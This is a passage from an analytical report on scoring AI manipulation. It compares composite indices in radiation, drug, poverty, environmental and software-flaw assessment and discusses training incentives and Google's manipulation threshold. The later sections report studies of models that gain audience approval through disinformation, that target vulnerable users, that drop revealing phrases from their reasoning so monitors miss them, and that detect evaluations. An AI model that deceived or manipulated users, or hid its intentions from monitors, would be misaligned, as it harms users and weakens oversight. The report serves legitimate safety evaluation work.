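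| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Luna and Sonnet swap places because the benchmarks differ greatly in size. Two of them supply 183 of the 349 measures of harmful behaviour, so they have 52% of the weight when every conversation counts equally and 8% when every benchmark does. Neither method is obviously better, because weighting by conversation lets large benchmarks dominate, and weighting by benchmark gives a benchmark with a single measure of harmful behaviour as much influence as one with 109.

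However, Terra came first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last by both methods, and all ten models kept the same order on helpful behaviour. The weights matter little when one model does better than another on nearly everything. An index of manipulation would probably be less stable, because models' rankings agreed only weakly across the few manipulation tasks that researchers have compared.

ImpactBench also publishes an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. Luna received a B− overall and Sonnet a C+. Luna did better at avoiding toxicity (B+ against C), but Sonnet did better at avoiding sexual and intimate behaviour (A against B). Luna also got an F for promoting learning, which someone choosing a homework assistant would miss if they looked only at the overall grade. Readers can trace the grades back to individual measures and transcripts, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat the results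 for each benchmark and measure as the main findings.

In December 2026, the AI safety and security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, 2026), a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Its main page shows each benchmark separately and gives no overall score. For example, the page lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6% for cheating on tasks, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns. The tracker groups the results into nine risk areas, one of which is harmful manipulation, and provides a report on each model.

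Combining these benchmarks would be difficult even if everyone agreed on the weights, because they count attempts differently. The chemical weapons results give the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. For another test, which hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads, iAfrica reports success rates within 15 attacks. The tracker's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons is 1.4% for one attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 19%. Using that figure instead would make the model's contribution to an average almost 14 times as large, even though the model would be no less safe.

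Missing results also make measures hard to combine. Gray Swan had tested 54 models on chemical weapons but only 20 on cheating. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results, while its report on Gemini 4 Neon had 8. An index would have to leave out models or benchmarks, or estimate the missing scores.

Separate results still allow some comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon on all three benchmarks that the main page shows for both, so ranking them on those three requires no weights. On the full tracker, different companies lead on different tests. iAfrica reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to mislead with hidden instructions. A company could quote whichever result suited it, although anyone could look up the others.

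The tracker still aggregates some results. Its cheating figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated constantly in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan combines results within each benchmark but not across benchmarks, which is sensible because the scenarios in a benchmark at least measure the same kind of event.

### When an index is defensible

An index needs a stated purpose, because the purpose determines what it should include. An index is easiest to defend when a developer uses it to track successive versions of one assistant in one setting, such as pension advice. As with a single cue rate, everything else can stay fixed between versions, including the weights. A general ranking of all models for all uses is much harder to defend, since a bank and a school would have good reasons to weight the measures differently.

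The builder should also justify the weights in terms that a reader can dispute. "We treat one point of opinion change as equivalent to 4 percentage points of cue rate" is more useful than "we weight both measures equally". The builder should set this exchange rate before seeing the results and state who chose it and why. The OECD argues that indices can be valid without objective weights as long as the whole process is transparent, but transparency only helps readers find bad weights and doesn't correct them.

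Publishing the components lets people with other priorities recalculate the index and see whether a good total hides a serious failing. It also shows a developer what to fix, because a score of 0.55 alone doesn't show whether the problem is guilt trips or misleading arguments.

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices. For models A, B and C, a builder could put 40%, 50% or 60% of the weight on cues, set the top of the opinion scale at 10 or 20 points, and use either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. That makes 12 versions of the index. C is the worst model in all 12, while A is worse than B in eight and better in four. Because the builder chose which versions to try, this does not mean there is a two-thirds chance that A is worse. The index supports rejecting C, but a buyer choosing between A and B still needs to decide how much each kind of harm matters.

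## How other fields assess harms of different kinds

Other fields had to weigh different kinds of harm against each other long before anyone measured AI manipulation. Regulators around the world use a single number to limit radiation exposure. Researchers have also ranked drugs by a single number, but critics consider the whole exercise misguided. The international standard for environmental assessment forbids companies to add up different kinds of damage when they publicly compare their products with a competitor's.

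### Radiation: many organs, one kind of harm

A nuclear worker may breathe in radioactive dust that mainly irradiates the lungs and, in the same year, stand near equipment that exposes the whole body. A regulator needs to know whether the two exposures together exceed a limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, or ICRP, adds them up using a quantity called effective dose (E), which its 2007 recommendations define in two steps:

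Hₜ = Σ wᵣDₜᵣ

E = Σ wₜHₜ

D is the energy per kilogram that an organ or tissue (t) absorbs from one type of radiation (r). The weight wᵣ is 1 for X-rays and 20 for alpha particles, which do more damage for the same energy. Adding up the weighted doses from every type of radiation gives the organ's dose, H. The weight wₜ is the organ's share of the total harm when the whole body receives an even dose, so the weights for all organs and tissues add up to 1.

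| Organ or tissue | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| Bone marrow, colon, lung, stomach, breast, and a group of other organs averaged together | 0.12 |
| Ovaries or testes | 0.08 |
| Bladder, oesophagus, liver, thyroid | 0.04 |
| Bone surface, brain, salivary glands, skin | 0.01 |

If someone's lungs and thyroid each receive 10 millisieverts (mSv) and the rest of the body receives nothing, the effective dose is 10 × 0.12 + 10 × 0.04, or 1.6 mSv. The ICRP treats this as equivalent to 1.6 mSv spread evenly over the body.

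Adding the doses makes sense because they lead to the same kind of harm, mainly cancer years later, with a small allowance for hereditary disease in later generations. Researchers can also estimate how much each organ contributes. For cancer they relied mostly on data from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, and for hereditary disease on animal experiments.

Some cancers are much worse than others. *Effective doses and risks from medical diagnostic x-ray examinations* (Harrison et al., 2023) explains that the ICRP therefore adjusted the number of cancers for how often they kill, how much they affect survivors, and how many years of life they take. This required expert judgement because the data were limited. Skin cancer makes up 59% of the extra cancers in the ICRP's figures but only 0.7% of the cancer harm after the adjustment, because the common types are easy to treat.

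The main criticism of effective dose is that doctors often use it to judge the risk to a patient. Its weights are averages over both sexes and all ages, so the ICRP warns that it "cannot be used for the assessment of individual risk". Harrison's team calculated that a chest CT scan with an effective dose of 10 mSv would eventually cause cancer in about 1 in 450 girls under ten but only about 1 in 5,000 men in their sixties.

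Even so, the team considers effective dose a reasonable basis for assessing the potential risks of medical scans, if doctors allow for differences such as age. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021), a later ICRP guidance document, accepts it as "an approximate indicator of possible risk" but not as a substitute for an analysis by organ, age and sex. That seems right, because the differences between procedures can be far larger than the errors. A typical chest CT scan in the UK gives about 14 mSv and a simple chest X-ray about 0.01 mSv, so no plausible correction for age would reverse their order.

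Effective dose also leaves out some of the harm from radiation, such as burns and other direct tissue damage that appear at higher doses. To limit this damage, Harrison and colleagues recommend separate limits for the skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye, based on the energy each absorbs. So even the most successful index here has to be used alongside other measures.

The ICRP also warns against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations. If a billion people each received a thousandth of a millisievert, the ICRP's average risk figure of about 5.7% per sievert would imply 57 cases of serious harm. The ICRP considers such calculations unreasonable, because nobody knows whether risk stays proportional to dose at such low levels. Multiplying a barely detectable change in opinion by a billion chatbot users would have the same weakness.

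Changing the weights in a composite measure can also make it look as if the harm itself has changed. Between surveys in 2003 and 2011, the typical amount of radiation used for a chest CT scan in the UK rose by 25%, but the estimated effective dose rose from 5.8 to 14 mSv. Most of the increase came from the ICRP's new weights and body models. With the old conversion factor, the 2011 figure would have been about 7 mSv. Anyone who revises a manipulation index would likewise need to recalculate the scores of older AI models before claiming that newer ones are worse.

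Researchers could model a manipulation index on effective dose within a single kind of harm. For investment advice, they could randomly assign tactics to conversations, measure how much money people lose on average to each tactic, and weight the tactic by that loss. The index would still be a poor guide to what an individual would lose, since a false deadline might cost most users nothing but a recently widowed user thousands. It also would not cover a guilt trip that failed.

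### Drugs: many harms, one ranking

In 2010, David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published a ranking of 20 drugs by the harm they do in the UK. A group of experts scored the drugs on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and economic cost. The worst drug on each criterion scored 100, and the experts scored the others in proportion.

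The experts set the weights by swing weighting, in which they compared how much the difference between 0 and 100 mattered on one criterion with how much it mattered on another. If even the worst drug did little damage to the environment, that criterion would get a low weight, however much the experts cared about the environment. Each weight therefore depends on the range of harm its scale covers, which the phrase "equal weights" doesn't convey.

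Harm to others received 54% of the total weight and harm to users 46%. Alcohol came first with a score of 72, followed by heroin (55) and crack (54). Powder cocaine scored 27 and tobacco 26.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argue that even a perfect ranking of this kind could not tell a government which drugs to ban. They also fault the arithmetic, saying that the experts measured harm to users per person but harm to others mainly for society as a whole. Tobacco and GHB, a sedative, each scored 37 for harm to users, and tobacco scored 26 overall to GHB's 19. But the UK had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users, so few people would believe that tobacco did only a third more harm to society.

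Phillips disputes this description. He later ran a similar exercise in the US, described in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman et al., 2025). He told the US panel that the experts in earlier studies had considered both how badly a drug harms each user and how many people use it. But if they had done so consistently, they probably would not have given tobacco and GHB the same score.

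A deeper objection is that governments choose between policies, not between drugs. Ranking alcohol as the most harmful drug does not show that banning it would reduce harm. American Prohibition, for example, led to gang violence. Some of a drug's harms also come from its being illegal. Small illegal methamphetamine labs pollute their surroundings, and Caulkins and colleagues expect that this pollution would disappear if the drug were legal.

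They also question whether harms can be added together. A substance that caused dependence but no other harm would be no more concerning than water, and a deadly substance that nobody wanted to take, like arsenic, would be of little concern as a drug. The danger comes from the combination of dependence and other harm, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

Manipulation may work similarly. Suppose one assistant scores 1 for dishonesty and 0 for persuasiveness, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.5 on both. All three average 0.5, but only the third is likely to mislead people into harmful choices, because the first convinces nobody and the second tells the truth. Multiplying the scores gives 0, 0 and 0.25, which reflects outcome harm better than the average does. However, the product is a worse measure of process harm, because the first assistant scores 0 even though it wrongs the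 people it lies to.

Nutt's reply appeared alongside the critique in the journal *Addiction*. Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) reports that he defended the earlier 2007 version of the ranking as imperfect but "good enough to be useful". He also pointed out that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to one point on a scale when they assign it a legal class. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, supported him, arguing that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether, so even a flawed scale would be a great improvement. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public struggles with several dimensions, experts should help people understand them instead of accepting the limitation.

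Nutt is right that legal classes form a single scale, but a government still has to predict how placing a drug in each class would change its harms. The ranking is less useful for choosing a class than for challenging mistaken beliefs, such as that legal drugs do little harm. Alcohol ranked first, which makes that belief hard to defend even if the exact score of 72 means little.

The American ranking is useful in a similarly limited way. Seventeen experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria. Fentanyl came first with 90, followed by methamphetamine (84), crack (83), heroin (82) and alcohol (73), while magic mushrooms came last with 3. Fentanyl stayed first when the researchers gave no weight to deaths directly caused by a drug, or no weight to harm to users. Methamphetamine and crack changed places when only harm to others counted. The extremes of the ranking are therefore robust to changes in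 the weights, but the order of drugs with nearly equal scores is not.

Broman's team found that its experts' drug-harm scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 with earlier rankings from the UK, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and took this as evidence that the results were valid. Some agreement is unsurprising, since the studies used the same method and many of the same criteria. The team also found a correlation of −0.26 between the experts' scores and the strictness of US drug law, and concluded that the law is out of line with the evidence. Caulkins and colleagues had already rejected that inference, because a strict law may be keeping a drug's use and total harm low. Broman's panel added a criterion for legal consequences, such as imprisonment, so a drug could score as more harmful partly because it was illegal.

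Caulkins and colleagues would replace the ranking with a table of separate harms. Each drug would have at least two rows, one for harms under the present law and one for predicted harms under a different law. A developer could make a similar table for a chatbot, with one row for its present sales instructions and another for instructions that require it to mention side effects. The number of users should have its own column, because a mildly manipulative assistant with 100 million users may do more harm than a much more manipulative one with 50,000.

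### Poverty: counting harms that occur together

The Multidimensional Poverty Index combines deprivations in health, education and living standards. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed its counting method, and the United Nations adopted the index in 2010. Each dimension has a third of the weight. Health and education have two indicators each, weighted 1/6 apiece, and living standards has six, including electricity, clean water and flooring, weighted 1/18 apiece. A household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least 1/3.

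A household with a malnourished child, another child who is not in school, and no electricity has deprivations that add up to 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/18, or 7/18 (0.39), so it counts as poor. If the second child went back to school, the total would fall to 4/18 (0.22) and the household would no longer count as poor, although it would still have a malnourished child and no electricity.

The index for a country is H × A, where H is the share of people in poor households and A is their average deprivation score. If 30% of people are poor and their average score is 0.5, the index is 0.15. It rises when more people become poor or when poor people become deprived in another way.

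Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, criticised the index in *Guest Blog* (Green, 2010), a post on an Oxfam website. He agreed that poverty has many dimensions but objected to "adding up fundamentally different things in arbitrary ways". He argued that trade-offs should depend on the country and the policy, because a dimension that is urgent in one place may matter less in another. The World Bank's *A debate on multidimensional poverty indices* summarises his case as two questions about why the indicators should be combined at all and how anyone can choose the weights.

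The weights can be hard to defend. Child mortality is one of the health indicators, so a child's death adds 1/6 to a household's score. Lacking electricity, clean water and a solid floor adds the same amount (3/18), though few parents would consider the two equally bad.

Ravallion accepts some aggregation, but he would use several credible indices instead of one, and any weights would ideally match the choices of well-informed poor people. Someone building a manipulation index could similarly ask users how much they would pay to avoid, say, an assistant that exploits their loneliness. But manipulation can change the preferences behind their answers, so it would be better to ask people who know what the assistant does and haven't yet spent months talking to it.

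Alkire replied a day later in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index* (Green, 2010) that the index has a meaning of its own and that anyone can break it down into its parts. A government can see, for example, that poverty comes mainly from malnutrition in one region and from a lack of schools in another. Breaking the index down answers the complaint that the total hides the details, but it doesn't justify the weights.

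The strongest argument for the method is that it shows which deprivations occur together. For example, two villages might have two households each. In the first village, one household has both a malnourished child and a child out of school, and the other has neither. In the second, each household has one of the two problems. Separate indicators would be identical for both villages, because each problem affects half the households. Under the counting method, one household is poor in the first village and none are in the second.

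Separate indicators of manipulation could hide whether problems occur together. Suppose an assistant makes a false claim in 10% of conversations, conceals a sales commission in 10%, and discusses a decision that the user cannot reverse in 10%. If these are the same conversations, 10% of conversations have all three problems. If they are all different, 30% have one problem each. A profile that reports only the three rates would be the same in both cases. Researchers could distinguish the cases without weighting the problems by also reporting how many conversations contained two or three of them, but they would still have to choose which problems to count.

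### Environmental claims: no weighting in public comparisons

A life cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Analysts first combine emissions that cause the same problem. For example, they convert methane into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. This conversion takes some judgement about the period to consider but otherwise rests on physics. The assessment then has one result for each impact category, such as climate change, water use or toxicity.

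Combining the categories is much more contentious. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology quotes ISO 14044, the international standard for these assessments, which defines weighting as converting the results of different categories with numerical factors "based on value-choices". The standard forbids weighting in studies meant to support a public claim that one product is equal to or better than a competing product with the same function.

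The weights can decide which of two products looks better, as with models A and B on pension advice. Suppose making a juice carton uses less water than making a bottle but emits more carbon dioxide. Without the rule, each manufacturer could choose weights that favoured its own product and advertise a correctly calculated score.

*Weighting*, a guide by the consultancy PRé Sustainability, gives a different reason for the rule, namely that consumers are not experts in these assessments and won't know the implications of a single weighted score. But it acknowledges that anyone choosing on several criteria still makes value judgements, so the rule leaves the weighting to the shopper. That is fairer than leaving it to the seller, though a shopper who compares a dozen categories may just decide by the one they recognise.

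The rule still lets companies use weighted composite scores for internal decisions, such as which part of a product to redesign. A newer ISO technical document explains how to select weights and generate single scores, but it recommends no particular method because all of them depend on value choices. NIST offers several sets of weights in BEES, its online tool, but tells anyone making an environmental claim to use the unweighted results.

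The same division would suit manipulation scores. A developer could use an internal index to track its own assistant, but would not be allowed to advertise it as "40% less manipulative" than a rival based on weights it chose itself. It could still publish the result for each measure. The rule would need a fixed list of measures, because a company that can choose which results to publish can mislead people without weighting anything.

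### Software flaws: from a score to a decision

Security teams usually find more flaws in their software than they can fix at once. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions. Four concern how easily an attacker could use the flaw, three concern the damage, and one asks whether an attack could affect other parts of the system. If it could not, the formula is:

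Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that the attacker can read data, change it, or make the system unusable. Each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other letters stand for the route of attack, its complexity, the privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something first.

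The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) version 3.1 combines a software flaw's effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability into an impact score, then adds a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit. Suppose an easily exploited flaw lets anyone on the internet read every patient record in a hospital's database. Confidentiality is rated 0.56 and the other two are rated 0, which gives an impact score of 3.6. Adding 3.9 for exploitability brings the total to 7.5. An equally exploitable flaw that lets anyone crash the hospital's public website also scores 7.5, because availability is rated 0.56 and the other two are rated 0. The formula gives the three kinds of damage equal weight, and readers can't tell from the score alone which kind a flaw causes.

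Critics object to the arithmetic of CVSS. When an attack can affect other parts of the system, the version 3.1 formula includes a term raised to the 15th power, which is hard to explain to people who rely on the score. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* says the formula lacks justification and its scores do not correlate with which flaws attackers exploit. Art Manion, who had contributed to CVSS, also criticised it in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017).

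The answers that go into the formula are also unreliable, and calculating the score to one decimal place does not correct for that. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a follow-up survey in which 59 people rated flaws they had already rated in the main study, and 68% of the participants gave different severity ratings the second time. Most evaluators knew about such problems and still found the system useful.

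Mell, Spring and colleagues, in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, tested whether the version 3 formula represents the views of the experts who maintain it. According to NIST, which published the work, the formula matched those views closely but not perfectly, so users can treat it as a black box that does what its makers intended. This is a good answer to the criticism that the scores are arbitrary, but it does not show that the experts are right about which flaws are dangerous. Version 4, released in 2023, relies on expert judgement more openly, replacing the formula with a table of scores for groups of similar flaws.

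Defenders of CVSS mostly blame its problems on its users. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop that most of the problems come from treating it as a complete solution rather than one of many tools for measuring risk. The official user guide similarly says that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should assess risk with it alone. But people also use the score for other purposes because it is convenient. The payment card industry's rules, for example, require merchants to show that their systems have no flaw with a score of 4.0 or more. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argue that too many organisations treat the basic score as a measure of their own risk.

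The Software Engineering Institute developed an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the formula with a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an action. CERT/CC, the institute's security coordination team, lists design goals for SSVC that include producing decisions, using qualitative inputs and avoiding unjustified calculations. "Stakeholder-specific" means different organisations can use different trees, because a software supplier and a hospital have different choices to make about the same flaw.

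The US cybersecurity agency uses its own version, which CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes. The tree takes five inputs:

- whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw
- how much control it gives them
- whether they can automate the attack
- how far essential services depend on the affected system
- how badly an attack could affect public well-being

The result is one of four decisions, which from least to most urgent are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. If criminals are already using an automated attack to take over systems that keep a hospital running, the decision is Act, which means the hospital's leaders should get involved and its staff should fix the flaw as soon as possible.

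A decision tree still contains value judgements, because somebody has to decide which combinations of answers lead to Act. But readers can follow the path to a decision and dispute a particular step much more easily than they can dispute a 15th power in a formula. One serious answer also can't be hidden by an average unless the designer allows it. A tree gives less detail, though, so a team with 200 flaws in the same category needs another way to decide which to fix first. Assessors can also disagree about qualitative answers.

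The first question in a decision tree for an AI assistant might be whether the assistant gives advice on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as stopping a medicine or transferring a pension. The next questions could be whether it misleads people under ordinary instructions, and whether users choose differently than they would with an honest assistant. Depending on the answers, the result could be to keep monitoring the assistant, change its instructions, or stop it from advising on that subject. Nobody would need to convert different harms, such as guilt trips and lost pensions, into a common unit.

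### Endpoints, weights and decisions

The table compares the five fields on whether the harms share an endpoint, who sets the weights, and what decision the result serves. Software has two rows because CVSS and SSVC differ on the last two points.

| Field | Common endpoint | Who sets the weights | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Yes, mainly cancer | An international commission, using population data and expert judgement about severity | Whether exposure is within a limit |
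| Drugs | No | A panel of invited experts | How strictly to control a drug |
| Poverty | No | The designers of the index | Where poverty is worst and what to do about it |
| Environment | Only within each impact category | Companies, for internal use; nobody, in public comparisons | Which product a company may call better |
| Software, CVSS | No | The system's maintainers | How severe a flaw is, though many users also decide what to fix first |
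| Software, SSVC | No | No numerical weights, but the tree's designer decides where each path leads | How urgently to act |

No single endpoint for manipulation covers a lost pension, a neglected friendship and the wrong done by a failed guilt trip. Narrower endpoints exist, such as money lost to bad financial advice, and an index limited to one of these could eventually have weights based on evidence. An index of all the harms of manipulation would be closer to the drug rankings, where, according to Broman's team, "data cannot provide weights".

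Who chooses the weights matters more when data can't provide them. The American drug panel consisted of professionals, three of whom had recovered from drug problems. Broman's team acknowledges that politicians, police officers and current drug users might weight the harms differently, and recommends consulting the public. AI developers know the most about their systems but also benefit from lenient weights. A regulator could run separate panels of users, consumer advocates and clinicians, and publish the ranking each panel's weights produce. If every panel ranked the same assistant worst, their disagreement about weights would not affect the decision to reject it.

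The form of the result should depend on the decision. A legal limit on total exposure requires a number, so the ICRP fixes its standard weights by convention and has regulators treat the resulting doses as exact, even though the underlying science is uncertain. A regulator who can only approve an assistant, order changes or suspend it does not need a number. A score of 6.3 would be useful only after someone had decided where the boundaries between those actions lie, and SSVC suggests that they could draw those boundaries without calculating a score.

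## Using manipulation scores in training, release decisions and law

When a developer or regulator acts on a manipulation score, someone gains a reason to get a better score. A better score may then reflect less manipulation, or only a shift to kinds of manipulation the score doesn't measure. The form of this risk depends on whether the score is used to train a model, help decide whether to release it, or trigger a legal penalty.

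### Goodhart's law and the cost of rewarding one task

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, appeals to fear might be a fair sign that an AI sales assistant is dishonest, as long as nobody trains assistants to avoid them. Once a developer does, the assistant may still mislead people, but without appealing to fear.

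Some of the improvement will be illusory even if nobody games the score. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model whose true cue rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the judge's errors add independent variation of the same size. If both follow a normal distribution, the version with the lowest measured rate will look about 10.6 points better than average, but about half of that difference will come from judge errors that happened to favor it.

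Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how rewarding one task can worsen performance on another. In the simplest case, a worker divides effort between two tasks, cares only about the total effort, and will do both only if they pay equally at the margin. If the employer can't measure one task, any bonus for the other leads the worker to put all their effort into that one, and a fixed salary may work better. Economists often give the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores.

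The same thing happens more gradually when the tasks are only partly interchangeable. Suppose a safety team spends effort *a* on removing manipulative cues and effort *b* on finding misleading omissions. The company pays a bonus *w* for each unit of *a*, and the team values each unit of *b* at 1 because it cares about the work. If the cost of effort is a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2, the team does best when:

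a + b/2 = w

b + a/2 = 1

With a bonus of 1, the team puts 0.67 units into each task. With a bonus of 2, it puts 2 units into removing cues and none into finding omissions.

This reasoning applies better to a safety team than to the model the team works on, because a model has no fixed supply of effort to divide. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, along with any side effects.

### Rewarding a model for winning an audience

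In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied those side effects by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between two versions of each message, and the training reinforced the version the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false claims.

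The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models had instructions to remain truthful.

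The gains are measured in win rates rather than sales or votes in the usual sense. They show how far a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, so the 6.3% gain means it won about 56% of the contests. The abstract also combines results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain comes from a version of Llama whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from a version that gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

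The table gives matching results for text feedback.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

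The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about 3 more pitches among the 1,024 products in the test, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be chance. Llama produced less disinformation on social media, although it encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Still, problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, and that pattern is better evidence than most of the individual results.

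False claims cannot explain most of Llama's success in sales. Even if every flagged pitch won and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of winning, those pitches would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% under the first training method, while its win rate hardly changed. The false claims may be a by-product of training and not the reason it works, as with the drop in accuracy when Hackenburg and colleagues' models became more persuasive.

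El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time. The gain was therefore not limited to the simulated customers, but the test did not establish whether false claims influenced anyone.

A company that rewards an assistant for sales should therefore check separately whether the assistant is honest. The check in this experiment compared each pitch with the product description, so it could catch a pitch that invented a silicone watch case but would probably miss one that left out a defect.

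Training on customer ratings carries a similar risk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

An average score would barely reflect manipulation aimed only at vulnerable users. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a model that manipulated all of them and nobody else would have an overall manipulation rate of 2%. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Testers would need to include vulnerable users deliberately and report their results separately.

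Williams and Carroll also tried further safety training and filtering out bad replies with LLM judges. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Their models are old now, but any company that trains on thumbs-up ratings creates the same incentive. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their judgement, so the concern extends beyond the laboratory.

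### Penalising what a model writes about its own behaviour

Developers can also train against a process measure, for example by penalising a model whenever a monitor finds that its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might then mention shortcuts less often, but that would not show that it took fewer.

Manipulation scores that rely on a model's reasoning could fail in the same way. CogManip's judge, for instance, reads the private strategy that a model writes before each reply. If a developer trained a model to get lower scores from that judge, the model might stop writing "make her feel guilty" in its plan but still make users feel guilty.

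Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the Google model's safety documents. This protects the monitor's value as evidence but gives up an obvious way to correct the model. A developer could compromise by training with one judge and reserving another, with different scenarios and a different list of tactics, for testing. If the first judge's score improved much more than the second's, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to satisfy the first judge.

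A separate test is less useful if the model recognises it as a test. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much better than earlier models at detecting evaluations, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behaviour. A low cue rate in an obviously artificial scenario may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats customers.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

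Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a manipulation threshold in September 2025, in the third version of its rules for severe risks. The current definition, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

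The definition contains no number. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach the full threshold before its next assessment. The framework says these may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, but neither it nor the text on manipulation in the Gemini 3 Pro report gives a figure for manipulation. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it to be far from the full one and its risks acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This can be a reasonable response to an overcautious alert, but without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Google is correcting the threshold or loosening it to accommodate the model.

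Google DeepMind's focus on outcome harms in the Gemini 3 Pro report makes sense for deliberate misuse. A propagandist will tell the model to manipulate people anyway, so the danger depends mainly on how well the model succeeds.

But it also means that a model can use more manipulative tactics without affecting the release decision. Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to manipulate and when only asked to help a user decide. But it was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro in a study with 610 people, and Google DeepMind found it acceptable for release.

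A model described as "not significantly more effective" could still be considerably more effective. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, an outcome that occurs about half the time would have to become nearly 10 percentage points more common for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Four successive models could each add 5 points, 20 in total, without any of them differing significantly from the one before. Comparing every model with the same baseline would eventually reveal the increase.

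Outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro gave conflicting impressions. Kowal and colleagues found that it complied with almost any request to persuade. Testers working with Google used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses in a similar earlier version. The two tests used different prompts and counted different things, so both results may be right. Neither measured how far the model can change people's beliefs and behaviour, which is what Google's threshold concerns.

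The April 2026 version of the framework added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for models that could undermine human control, but not for manipulation. A model that regularly talked people into modest financial losses might therefore fall below all of the framework's levels. Google has other safety practices for less severe risks, but they do not include a comparable public threshold.

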